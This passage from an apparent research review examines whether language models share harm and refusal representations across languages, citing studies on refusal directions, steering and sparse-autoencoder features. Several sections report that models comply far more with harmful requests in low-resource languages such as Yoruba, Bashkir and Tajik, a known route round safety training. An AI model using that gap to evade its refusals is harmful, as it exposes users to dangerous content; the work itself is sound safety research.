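In the four-word example, this gives −0.99 for "harm". For a language model, $x_c$ can be the English harm direction, and the $x_j$ can be a few hundred other English concept directions, such as danger, shame, illness and bad food. The $y$ vectors are the directions for the same concepts, extracted in Swahili. This test doesn't need a map between the two spaces, and rotating either space doesn't change the score.

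A low score for the whole space also doesn't show that the two languages represent harm differently. Suppose each activation has 100 independent coordinates with equal variance, and only one of them, which represents harm, is shared between the languages. If the other 99 are unrelated across the languages, the similarities between prompts would have a correlation of only about 0.01, even though the harm directions are identical. Something like this may happen in mBERT. Xu, Zhang and colleagues could align its word classes across languages even though its relations between words hardly match. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that training models for closer alignment raises similarity scores without consistently improving their performance on tasks in other languages.

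When harm aligns badly in a low-resource language, the first explanation to rule out is that the model had too little training text in that language. This should affect most concepts that are equally rare in the training text, so researchers can compare $s_c$ for harm with $s_c$ for morally neutral concepts of similar frequency. If all the scores are low, the model has probably learned the language poorly. If the scores are low only for harm and closely related concepts, the model may have a different concept of harm in that language, although a bad translation of the harm prompts would produce the same pattern.

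Repeating the English-to-English control would give a more direct answer. Zhou and colleagues' models come in versions trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes per language, so researchers could extract a harm direction from a small English model and compute $s_c$ between it and the harm direction from the largest English model. If the model trained on 10 megabytes of English matches the largest English model as poorly as the model trained on 10 megabytes of Swahili does, the low Swahili score is no evidence of a different moral concept. These models are far smaller than commercial ones and may represent harm only crudely, so a simpler contrast, such as good and bad, would be a sensible starting point.

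## A shared space or an English one?

If the harm directions for Swahili, Thai and English all match, the model may map every language into a neutral space, or it may convert Swahili and Thai into something close to English and do most of its processing there. Either would produce high cosine similarities and good transfer, so a match alone is not enough to distinguish them.

The difference hardly matters for a word like "lemon", but it could matter for values. For example, a user might ask for help keeping a terminal diagnosis from an elderly parent. Many English speakers would call this deceiving the patient, while many families in some countries regard it as a kindness. If the model converts the request into its nearest English equivalent before judging it, the judgement may follow English-language norms whatever language the user writes in.

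Researchers have looked for an English space in two ways. One is to decode middle-layer activations into words and see which language appears. The other is to compare an activation with the typical activations for each language and see which it resembles.

### Reading the middle layers as words

The debate began with Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, who studied Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was about 90 percent English. They used a method called the logit lens. A model normally turns only its last activation into a prediction, by comparing it with a vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary:

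$$p(t) = \frac{e^{u_t \cdot h}}{\sum_s e^{u_s \cdot h}}$$

The logit lens applies this step to an earlier activation, as if the model had to answer at once.

In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate. In the largest model, the first 40 of 80 layers decoded to no clear word. English words like "flower" dominated from layer 41 to 70, even though the task involved only French and Chinese, and the Chinese word overtook them only in the last ten layers.

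Wendler and colleagues also measured how strongly Llama-2's activations pointed towards vocabulary tokens of any kind. Until about layer 70, this was only around 20 percent of the value for a typical token's own vector, so most of the activation held information that the logit lens can't decode. They suggest that the middle layers hold concepts that lie closer to English words than to other words, not that the model translates into English. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a similar picture from later work, in which a model maps the input language into a shared concept space, processes the concepts there, and maps the result to the output language.

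The formula also exaggerates small differences. If "flower" scores 12 and its Chinese equivalent scores 9, "flower" gets about 20 times the probability, although the activation points towards both. English may also appear first partly because the vocabulary has a whole token for the English word but splits the other language's word into fragments. When the task was to repeat a word, Chinese rose in probability alongside English, while in the other languages English rose first. All the Chinese words in the test were single tokens, compared with 13 percent of the Russian ones.

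### Steering, tracing and mixing

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) moved from single words to open-ended text. The researchers had four models generate sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared when they decoded the layers. For Mandarin, which shares no spellings with English, the English equivalent appeared for 71 percent of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69 percent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 percent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 percent in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. Most of these words were nouns and verbs. In Llama and Aya, grammatical words such as articles and prepositions seldom appeared in English first.

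They then used sentences in each language to build steering vectors for topics such as animals, and added these vectors while the models wrote in English, Dutch, French, German or Mandarin. English vectors generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. Schut and colleagues argue that in a universal space, vectors from every language would work about equally well.

This is better evidence for an English space than decoded words are, because it shows an effect on the output. But English vectors could also outperform the others in a neutral space if they were more accurate estimates of the same direction. The models had seen far more English, and Llama-3.1 split the English target words into an average of 1.4 tokens and the German and Dutch ones into about 2.1. Injecting English representations can also improve a model's performance, which *Separating Syntax from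 Language* (2026) counts as a sign of an English intermediate space, but the same explanation could apply there.

Two further experiments used facts about capital cities. In causal tracing, researchers add noise to the part of a prompt that names the country, then restore one clean activation at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. The activations that did so were in similar layers across languages. This is weak evidence of a shared space, since a model could store different representations for two languages in the same layers.

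The other experiment mixed the activations for a fact in two languages. If each activation is the sum of a fact and a language, then a mixture of Dutch and English keeps the fact intact:

$$\alpha\, h_{\text{nl}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{en}} = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

The models answered from such mixtures of two languages about as accurately as from each language separately, though they tended to answer in English. Schut and colleagues take this tendency as a further sign of an English-centred space. But the models could equally store facts in a language-neutral form and tend to produce English only at the output stage. The results are therefore clearer evidence of an English advantage than of an English representation.

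### How far the answer depends on the probe

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested whether different methods find the same language when applied to the same activations. They used up to 12 models, from GPT-2 to Apertus-8B, which scored among the highest on a multilingual exam. The study covered up to 27 languages, including Thai but not Swahili.

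One set of prompts contained 882 exam questions in ten languages, none of them English. From each layer, the researchers decoded short continuations and ran a language identifier on them. They did this with the raw logit lens and with a tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction to make a middle-layer activation resemble the final one. Their third method never decodes words. It fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution $N$ to each language's activations at each layer, with mean $\mu_\ell$ and spread $\Sigma_\ell$, and computes the probability that a new activation belongs to language $\ell$:

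$$q(\ell \mid h) = \frac{N(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_k N(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}$$

The three methods gave different answers in the later layers:

| Method | Language it tended to find | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit lens | Much more English | Middle layers may not use the format that the final step expects |
| Tuned lens | The prompt's language | Its training rewards matching the final output, which is not in English |
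| Gaussian model | The prompt's language, with less English than the raw lens | A constant language offset may decide the result |

Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it could remove the English signal they were looking for.

The raw lens and the Gaussian model disagreed most between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1-8B, where the raw lens still produced a lot of English but the Gaussian model already favoured the prompt's language. In Apertus, both methods found little English. However, the Gaussian model assigned some non-English prompts to English in Llama-2, and many more for a short stretch of layers in Aya-23-8B.

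Bayazit and colleagues also compared ten training checkpoints from each of OLMo-2 and Apertus. Agreement between decoding and the Gaussian model stayed low throughout. Changing the subject of the questions made little difference, as did instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. The researchers had expected instruction tuning to push models towards English, because its data is often less multilingual than the original training text.

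The Gaussian result is compatible with an English concept space. A language model could represent harm in Turkish exactly as it does in English and add a constant Turkish offset, which the Gaussian model would detect. The offset cancels out of a difference in means, so the two languages' harm directions would still be the same.

The surrounding text can also affect how similarly a model appears to represent different languages. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* reports that language differences accounted for 25.7 percent of the variation among word activations in a translation model, but only 3.8 percent when the words appeared inside the same English sentence. Putting Swahili and Thai requests in an English template could therefore make their representations look more alike than they are.

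Some of the earlier conclusions hold up. Bayazit and colleagues also found English words in Llama-2's later layers when it translated between two other languages. The effect was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus. So English words are easy to decode from English-heavy models, and the training mix probably affects how easy. But the logit lens cannot establish that these models work in English, because other ways of decoding the same activations give a different language. Bayazit and colleagues did not test interventions, so their findings do not confirm or challenge the steering results.

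### Sharing that English does not explain

Grammar is a useful test case because English lacks some distinctions that other languages make. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90 percent English, and Aya-23-8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of active features, each with its own direction. For each grammatical concept and language, they listed the 32 features that most affected a probe for that concept. Up to half of these features were the same across languages.

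One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. English marks gender in little more than its pronouns, so translating into English would lose most of this information. Deleting the features that at least two languages shared cut the Llama probes' average accuracy to 61 percent, close to chance. Deleting only the most widely shared quarter of those features cut it to 64 percent. Changing a single feature often changed the tense or grammatical number of a translation. Brinkmann and colleagues still expect the concepts to lean towards the way English handles them, and warn that sharing could introduce bias where languages attach different connotations to the same category.

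In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied word meanings with activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another. They averaged Llama-2-7B's activations for "book" across prompts that translated it between pairs of languages such as German and Italian, then inserted the average into a prompt for translating "lemon" from French to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "book", with higher probability than when the activations came from a single prompt. None of the prompts included English.

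If each language had its own unrelated concept of a book, the average should have been incoherent. The result is strong evidence against unrelated concepts, and it held in several other models, but it doesn't rule out an English space. If the model had converted every source word into an English-like "book", averaging the copies would have worked just as well.

Models that have never seen English avoid this problem. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained a small model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread across the languages:

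$$H(f) = -\sum_\ell p_\ell(f) \log p_\ell(f)$$

where $p_\ell(f)$ is the share of feature $f$'s activity that occurs in language $\ell$. The score was low in the early layers, peaked in layers 5 and 6 of 12, and fell again towards the output. Models with between 20 and 90 percent English had the same pattern.

A shared space can evidently form without English, but it may still favor English in a model trained mostly on English. In the same study, the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from 77 to 84 percent as the English share of the training text grew. But the non-English languages overlapped even more with one another, at 89 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are connected through English. These models had at most 178 million parameters, so larger ones may differ.

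Separately trained models provide similar but weaker evidence. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) used translations of *The Little Prince* to rotate the sentence vectors of a French model onto those of a Chinese model, with no English model involved. They also paired each of these models with an English one. Across the three pairings, held-out sentences had an average correlation only 0.115 above the level for untrained models.

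### Tests that separate the two readings

Leaving English out of a transfer test is a start, as refusal studies have done with directions from German, Chinese and Thai. Success is not enough, because Swahili and Thai could both match by way of English. The three cosines between Swahili, Thai and English directions are more informative. Suppose that each direction consists of a common core and a part peculiar to that language, and that the peculiar parts are perpendicular to the core and to one another. Each cosine is then the product of the two languages' cosines with the core, so the cosine between English and the core is

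$$r_{\text{en}} = \sqrt{\frac{\cos(\text{sw},\text{en})\,\cos(\text{th},\text{en})}{\cos(\text{sw},\text{th})}}$$

If English is itself the core, $r_{\text{en}}$ is 1. For example, if the cosine with English is 0.7 for Swahili and 0.6 for Thai, an English core would give a cosine of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 between Swahili and Thai. If the measured value is 0.7 instead, $r_{\text{en}}$ is about 0.77, and the same calculation gives about 0.90 for Swahili. The Swahili and Thai directions would then share something that the English direction lacks.

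Noise biases this test towards English. The English direction is usually the most reliable, so it will look closest to the core unless researchers first correct each cosine for reliability. Translating every prompt from English creates a similar bias, so some prompts should be written originally in Swahili or Thai. The languages should also be unrelated, because related languages such as German and English may share features that are not part of the core.

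Another clue is whether steering works better from one language to another than the reverse, which cosine similarity can't show because it is symmetric. Researchers can steer each language with the direction from every other language and compare the results within each receiving language, since some languages are easier to steer than others. If the space is English, English directions should work best almost everywhere, as Schut and colleagues found. To test whether English directions work better only because they are estimated more accurately, researchers can compute the English direction from fewer prompts, until it is no more reliable than the Swahili one. If it still works better, greater accuracy doesn't explain its advantage.

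Another control is to test a model trained mostly on a language other than English. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) describes a view in which the shared space is built around the dominant training language, which is usually but not always English. On that view, Japanese directions should work best in a mostly Japanese model. If English directions still worked best, the cause might be better English prompts.

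Neither test shows whose norms the model applies. A neutral space can carry English norms if most of what the model read about right and wrong was in English, and an English-like space can contain the knowledge that families elsewhere view withholding a diagnosis from a patient differently. Wendler and colleagues left culturally sensitive tasks to future work, and Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts. To find out whose norms the model applies, researchers need prompts on which two cultures disagree.

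For example, native speakers of English and Japanese could each rate how dishonest various acts are, using localised prompts with the same facts. Researchers would then score the Japanese prompts on the model's honesty direction, with higher scores meaning more dishonest, and fit

$$\text{score}(x) = a + b_{\text{en}} R_{\text{en}}(x) + b_{\text{ja}} R_{\text{ja}}(x)$$

where $R_{\text{en}}$ and $R_{\text{ja}}$ are the two groups' average ratings of act $x$. A large $b_{\text{en}}$ and a small $b_{\text{ja}}$ would mean that the model's representation follows English speakers' judgement even in Japanese. The acts must include many on which the groups disagree, or the two ratings will be too similar to separate.

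The test should also separate a prompt's language from its setting by presenting each act in both languages for each country, including a Japanese prompt about a hospital in Ohio and an English one about a hospital in Osaka. If the score depends on the country but not the language, the model may have one concept of dishonesty that it adjusts to local expectations. Researchers should extract the honesty direction only from acts that both groups agree on, so that neither group's view of the disputed cases is built into it.

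## Harmfulness and refusal: what the tests have found

Some researchers have concluded that the refusal direction is universal, and others that low-resource languages keep less than a tenth of it. They disagree mostly because they measured different things. Adding the English direction makes models refuse more often in every language tested, but without this addition, harmful prompts in low-resource languages often move activations only slightly along that direction. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the remaining disagreement.

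### Seven values in sixteen languages

Xu and colleagues ran the first broad comparison in 2024. Besides harmfulness, they studied toxicity, truthfulness, fairness, commonsense morality, deontology (whether a duty or an excuse is reasonable) and utilitarianism (which of two events is more pleasant). They tested three sizes each of LLaMA2-chat, Qwen-chat and BLOOMZ. LLaMA2-chat's training text was about 90 percent English. Qwen-chat was trained mainly on English and Chinese, and BLOOMZ on a more even mix of languages, with 30 percent English.

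Harmfulness was the easiest value to detect. Averaged over 16 languages, the harm directions of LLaMA2-chat-7B sorted 98.7 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 90.2 percent for toxicity, 79.8 for truthfulness and 66.3 for fairness. But a score this close to 100 leaves almost no room to see differences between languages. The test set had only 103 pairs, and differences in topic and format probably explain some of the accuracy.

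How well the directions agreed across languages depended on the mix of languages in the training data. In LLaMA2-chat-7B, the directions for the other languages agreed more with one another than with those for English. In BLOOMZ-7B1, the outliers were Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, each of which made up 0.5 percent or less of the training text. The directions for Tamil and Telugu, which belong to the same language family, still agreed closely with each other. So did those for Swahili and Chichewa, which also share a family.

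Family relationships between languages mattered more widely once Xu and colleagues accounted for the amount of training text. Across all language pairs in LLaMA2-chat-7B, the correlation between genetic similarity and agreement of directions was −0.04. It rose to 0.77 when they calculated it separately for pairs with and without English and averaged the two results. The exact figure is unreliable because one of the two correlations rests on only 11 pairs, but the correlation rose in all nine models.

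Transfer mostly ran one way, from high-resource to low-resource languages. Among the eight languages that LLaMA2 and BLOOMZ have in common, no transfer to English succeeded in LLaMA2-chat-7B, while six of seven transfers to Indonesian did. A transfer counted as successful if the first language's directions worked at least as well in the second language as that language's own. This is easier when the second language's own directions are poor, so the test makes one-way results more likely. In BLOOMZ-7B1, however, all seven transfers to English succeeded.

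The figures for agreement and transfer are averages over all seven values, so they don't give separate results for the harm direction. Of the 103 harmful test requests, LLaMA2-chat-70B complied with none in English, but with 27 percent in Catalan and 20 percent in Korean. The 7-billion-parameter version complied with 1 percent in English, 9 percent in Catalan and 11 percent in Korean. Xu and colleagues suggest that the larger model did worse outside English because it was better at following instructions.

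### Parallel directions, uneven refusal

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* studied refusal in 14 languages. The researchers built a dataset called PolyRefuse by machine-translating harmful and harmless English prompts into the 13 other languages. They gave three models 572 harmful prompts in each language and used a classifier to judge the replies. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts each model complied with and a score for how well it separated harmful from harmless prompts internally.

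| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: complied | Separation | Qwen2.5-7B: complied | Separation | Gemma-2-9B: complied | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 0.50 | 9.6 | 0.39 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5 | 0.22 | 13.5 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 0.23 | 14.9 | 0.20 | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 0.24 | 21.0 | 0.21 | 4.5 | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.32 | 74.0 | 0.29 | 56.6 | 0.23 |

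For each language, the researchers extracted a refusal direction from the template tokens that follow the user's instruction. They compared it with the other languages' difference-in-means vectors at every layer. Agreement was highest near the layers where they extracted the directions, such as layer 12 in Llama. The researchers describe the directions as approximately parallel.

This agreement may come partly from how the researchers selected the prompts. Before extracting a direction, they dropped the harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse in that language. The parallel directions are therefore good evidence that when the model refuses, it does so in much the same way in every language. They are weaker evidence about the harmful prompts that the model answered, which were the majority in Yoruba.

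To explain those failures, the researchers measured separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let $a$ be the average distance to the other prompts in its own group (harmful or harmless), and $b$ the average distance to the prompts in the other group. The prompt's score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the silhouette score is the average over all prompts. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. English had the highest score in all three models, and the researchers argue that weaker separation elsewhere leaves models open to harmful requests in other languages.

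This broadly distinguishes English from the other languages, but it doesn't explain which of the others fail. In Llama, Yoruba had a separation score of 0.32 and German only 0.22, yet the model complied with 83 percent of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5 percent in German. Qwen also had both higher separation and higher compliance in Yoruba than in German. Gemma was the only model in which Yoruba had both the lowest separation of the five languages and the highest compliance.

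The researchers attribute Yoruba's score to harmful prompts that lie close together but are poorly separated from harmless ones. Tight grouping can raise a silhouette score even when separation is poor, because the score is a ratio. Suppose a typical German prompt lies 10 units from its own group and 12.8 from the other, which gives a score of 0.22. If the distances in Yoruba were 4 and 5.9, the score would be 0.32, even though the gap between the distances would be only 1.9, compared with 2.8 in German. Refusal probably depends on a prompt's absolute distance along the refusal direction, which the silhouette score doesn't measure.

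Aziz and colleagues scored prompts along a direction averaged over ten high-resource languages and compared the scores with refusal rates in 23 languages. In low-resource languages, harmful prompts still tended to score higher than harmless ones, but their scores had shifted down, away from the range associated with refusal. Llama refused 83.5 percent of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but 32.5 percent in low-resource ones. A shift in scores can leave a silhouette score unchanged, because moving both groups by the same amount does not change the distances between prompts.

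### Adding the English direction

Geometric similarity between languages' refusal directions can only suggest that the languages share a refusal mechanism. The best causal evidence comes from adding one language's refusal direction to the activations for another language's prompts. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, adding the English, German or Thai direction reduced compliance with harmful requests to close to zero in most languages. Yoruba was the main exception. In Gemma, the English direction reduced compliance with harmful Yoruba prompts only from 58 to 28 percent.

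Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, so Ivanova repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Adding the English direction had these effects on compliance with harmful requests:

| Language | Before | After | Raw drop | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 96% |
| Bashkir | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 53% |
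| Tajik | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 53% |

The raw drops make Belarusian look like the language in which the English direction worked least well. But compliance in Belarusian started at 0.24, so it could not have fallen by more than 0.24. A fairer measure is the share of the original compliance that the intervention removed:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{c_{\text{before}} - c_{\text{after}}}{c_{\text{before}}}$$

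For Belarusian this is 0.23/0.24, or about 96 percent. For Bashkir and Tajik it is about 53 percent, so the ranking reverses. The drop in Yoruba in Gemma is 52 percent, but the similarity to Bashkir and Tajik could be a coincidence because the Yoruba figure comes from a different model.

The share can also mislead, because models may start so far from refusing in Bashkir and Tajik that an equally strong push tips fewer prompts into refusal. One way to allow for this is to compare odds. In Belarusian, the odds of compliance fell from 0.24/0.76 to 0.01/0.99, a factor of about 31. If adding the direction had divided the odds by 31 in the other languages too, compliance would have fallen to about 19 percent in Bashkir and 27 percent in Tajik. It actually fell to 41 and 43 percent, and rounding in the Belarusian figures can't account for the gap. So the English direction seems to have been less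 effective in Bashkir and Tajik, even after allowing for their higher starting compliance.

Aziz and colleagues varied how much of the direction they added and found that low-resource languages needed more of it to reach their highest refusal rate, though some harmful prompts still weren't refused. This fits the downward shift in scores, since a prompt that starts with a lower score needs a larger increase. Using a fixed amount chosen because it works in English will therefore tend to understate how much of the refusal mechanism the languages share.

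Researchers have also found the reverse effect, in which removing the English direction weakens refusal in other languages.

These experiments show that the English refusal direction can produce refusals in Bashkir. They don't show whether the model recognises harm in Bashkir, because adding a refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and the compliance figures here cover only harmful ones.

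This distinction may also help explain why, in Ivanova's results, adding the English refusal direction removed over half of the compliance in Bashkir, even though the two languages' refusal directions were nearly orthogonal. At layer 30, where she extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with it, while the Belarusian direction was closely aligned with it. The Tajik and Yoruba directions also diverged substantially from the English one. The cosine depends on how Bashkir prompts move the activations, whereas the effect of adding a direction depends on how later layers respond to the changed activations. Those layers could respond to the English direction in any language, even if Bashkir prompts seldom activate it.

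Bashkir and Tajik agreed better with English at other layers (around 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik). The model could be processing these languages at different layers than English. The better agreement could also be chance, because the search covered many layers and token positions. Ivanova gives confidence intervals for the compliance rates and silhouette scores, but these don't show whether a fresh sample of prompts would give the same directions or peaks.

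Silhouette scores at layer 30 roughly followed refusal:

| Language | Complied before steering | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |

The pattern is much clearer here than in the three models above. It's hard to know how much weight to give it, because Yoruba scored 0.085 here and 0.288 in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, while the English scores differed little (0.356 and 0.389). Five languages in one model are also too few to establish a general relationship.

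Belarusian may not be a very demanding test of low-resource transfer. A standard classification of languages by available data puts it in the same class as Thai, above Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. It is also closely related to Russian, which was probably common in the model's training data. Yoruba has about nine times as many native speakers as Belarusian, but the model refused harmful requests far less often in Yoruba, so the number of speakers is a poor guide to how safe a model will be in a given language.

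### Four African languages

The strongest evidence against a shared direction comes from Oppong and colleagues, who tested Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They computed a direction from harmful and safe prompts in each language and asked how much of the English direction it contained. With $r_{\text{en}}$ for the English direction and $r_\ell$ for the direction in language $\ell$, before either is scaled to length 1, the retained share is

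$$R = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} = \cos(r_{\text{en}}, r_\ell)\,\frac{\lVert r_\ell \rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}} \rVert}$$

At layer 16, literal translations gave these percentages:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.1 | −0.6 | −7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.4 | −1.6 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 8.6 |

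Swahili in Llama is the only combination of language and model with a share above 10 percent, and half the shares are negative. A share can be low because the direction points a different way from the English one, is shorter, or both. The Swahili direction in Llama had a cosine of 0.46 with the English direction and was about 59 percent as long, which gives 27 percent. Even a perfectly parallel direction of that length would have retained only 59 percent. Native speakers also judged that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili, which gives the exception some behavioural support.

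Prompts that native speakers had rewritten to fit local usage gave similar results. They retained less than literal translations in 10 of the 12 combinations, but never by more than about 3 percentage points. In most cases the literal prompts retained so little that the localised ones could hardly retain less. The study is therefore a weak test of whether local phrasing gets past a safety mechanism that works on literal translations. A proper test would need languages in which the literal versions reliably trigger refusal.

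Oppong and colleagues do not report how reliable their African-language directions are. They found that a probe could separate safe from unsafe English prompts very well, but they report no equivalent check for the other four languages. They also do not report extracting any direction twice from separate samples. The high cosines between literal and localised directions do not establish reliability, because both directions came from the same safe prompts and closely related harmful ones.

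Noise in the Swahili direction would pull the study's cosines towards zero but hardly change the retained shares, because it barely affects the dot product. So noise could explain some of the near-zero cosines, but probably not the low retained shares.

The safe prompts are a more serious problem, because the English ones came from a different dataset than those for any of the African languages. Suppose the English and Swahili directions contain the same harm component, of length 1. Suppose each also contains a component of length 3 that reflects how its safe dataset differs from its harmful one, and that these two components are perpendicular to the harm component and to each other. The dot product of the two directions is then 1 and the squared length of each is 1 + 9 = 10, so the retained share and the cosine are both 10 percent, even though the harm component is identical. If the dataset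 components pointed in opposite directions instead, both values could be negative.

To measure behaviour, Oppong and colleagues calculated the probability that the models would begin a response with one of a fixed set of refusal phrases. The average was about 1 percent for both literal and localised prompts, which suggests that refusals were rare, though a model that declined in other words would also score low. They describe their evidence as correlational and recommend intervention experiments as the next step. An obvious one would be to add the English direction to Hausa or Twi prompts. A strong effect would show that the refusal mechanism is available in those languages even though the prompts don't activate it.

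### Features that predict harmful replies

A single direction can hide differences between its components. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of Llama, Qwen and Gemma into individual features. They asked the models, in English and seven other languages, questions about hazardous uses of technology, and used three other models to judge whether each reply was harmful. For each language and layer, they picked the five features that best predicted harmful replies (harm features) and the five that best predicted harmless ones (harmless features).

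To compare two languages, they matched each feature in one language's list with the most similar feature in the other's and averaged the cosine similarities. In the late layers, where the features predicted replies best, English matched no other language well. Its highest average cosine was 0.09 in Llama, 0.25 in Qwen and 0.10 in Gemma. Some other pairs matched closely. In Qwen, for example, the harmless features for Indonesian and Vietnamese had an average cosine of 0.75.

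English stood out less in Llama, where late-layer features matched poorly for every pair of languages. The best pair had an average cosine of only 0.17 for harm features and about 0.28 for harmless ones. In both Llama and Gemma, agreement between languages was highest in the middle layers, before the features became most predictive. In Gemma's middle layers, the harmless features for German and Chinese had an average cosine of 0.62.

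The isolation of English and the success of the English refusal direction concern different things, so the two results need not conflict. Upadhyaya and Sikdar labelled features by the model's reply, not by whether the request was harmful. A "harm feature" therefore predicts that the model will comply, and may have little to do with recognising harm. The judges also counted incoherent replies as harmless, so some "harmless features" might reflect confusion instead of refusal.

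Five features per language is also a very small sample. The autoencoder for Qwen had more than 100,000 features per layer, so two languages could share dozens of relevant ones but rank them differently. English may also differ because the questions were originally in English and were machine-translated into the other seven languages. Features that respond to translated text could make those languages resemble one another more than they resemble English. Translation could also explain why English was the outlier in Xu and colleagues' results for LLaMA2-chat-7B.

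The feature study included interventions, which are better evidence that the features matter. Suppressing the five harm features while the models answered Hindi prompts reduced the share of harmful replies from 27.2 to 8.2 percent in Llama, from 50.9 to 19.6 percent in Qwen and from 10.9 to 7.5 percent in Gemma. Relative to each model's baseline, these are reductions of 70, 61 and 31 percent. But only 76 percent of Llama's replies and 79 percent of Qwen's were fully fluent afterwards, compared with 95 percent of Gemma's. Incoherent replies counted as harmless, so some of the apparent gain in safety may be due to damaged text.

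The replies also shifted out of Hindi in Llama and Qwen, where the harm features had pointed in similar directions to the features that identify Hindi. They stayed in Hindi in Gemma, where the two sets of features were nearly unrelated. A second experiment, which replaced Vietnamese features with Chinese ones, gave a similar result. In Qwen, where the two languages' harm features were most alike, the share of output lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar repeated the experiment with features unrelated to language identity, it fell by only about 1 point, though harmful replies also fell by less. Qwen's late layers seem to partly mix how the model replies with which language it uses, and comparing average refusal directions would not reveal this.

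### Why the results differ

The most direct conflict is between Oppong and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues, who both tested Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5-7B, reading the final token at neighbouring layers (16 and 15). Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts in all their low-resource languages scored well above harmless ones along a direction derived from high-resource languages. The average difference between harmful and harmless prompts should therefore point partly along that direction, but Oppong and colleagues found retained shares of about −1 percent for Swahili and Amharic.

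The model, layer and languages can't explain this conflict. Aziz and colleagues averaged over ten languages to get their direction, while Oppong and colleagues used only English, but the prompts seem a more likely cause. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless prompts into every language, so a mismatch between datasets would affect all their directions similarly. A simple check would be to rerun Oppong and colleagues' analysis with one translated set of safe prompts. If the retained shares stayed near zero, the case against a shared direction would be much stronger.

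A direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts without representing harm, even when the harmless prompts are the same in every language. Balani and Panda argue that the separation found by Aziz and colleagues depends on harmless prompts that look nothing like the harmful ones. They tested an English-trained probe on Qwen2.5-7B. In Amharic, its AUROC was 0.977 with harmless prompts that were easy to distinguish, but 0.561, close to guessing, with ones that resembled harmful prompts. In French, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.993. The pattern was similar in Aya-Expanse-8B, where the Amharic score fell from 0.912 to 0.547.

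Poor translation could also produce this drop. To check, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how much of the wording survived. Telugu and Vietnamese had similar scores, but the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. This rules out some translation problems but not mistranslated idioms, which matter most here because many of the look-alike prompts depend on an English idiom, such as killing a computer process. A translator might render "kill" with a word used only for living things, and translating it back would return "kill". The prompt would score well even if it sounded violent or meaningless to a native speaker.

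So it isn't clear whether models fail to recognise harm in Amharic or the harmless Amharic prompts no longer read as harmless. Native speakers could test this by writing look-alike pairs from scratch, using words that are ambiguous in Amharic. If the probe still scored close to 0.5, poor recognition of harm would be the more likely explanation.

The results also depend on where researchers read the activations. The PolyRefuse researchers and Ivanova read the template tokens after the instruction, and chose the position and layer where the direction had the most influence on refusal. Oppong and colleagues compared directions at one fixed layer. If a language's refusal signal is strongest elsewhere, as it seemed to be for Bashkir, their method would miss it. But choosing the most influential position makes the direction more likely to reflect refusal rather than recognition of harm.

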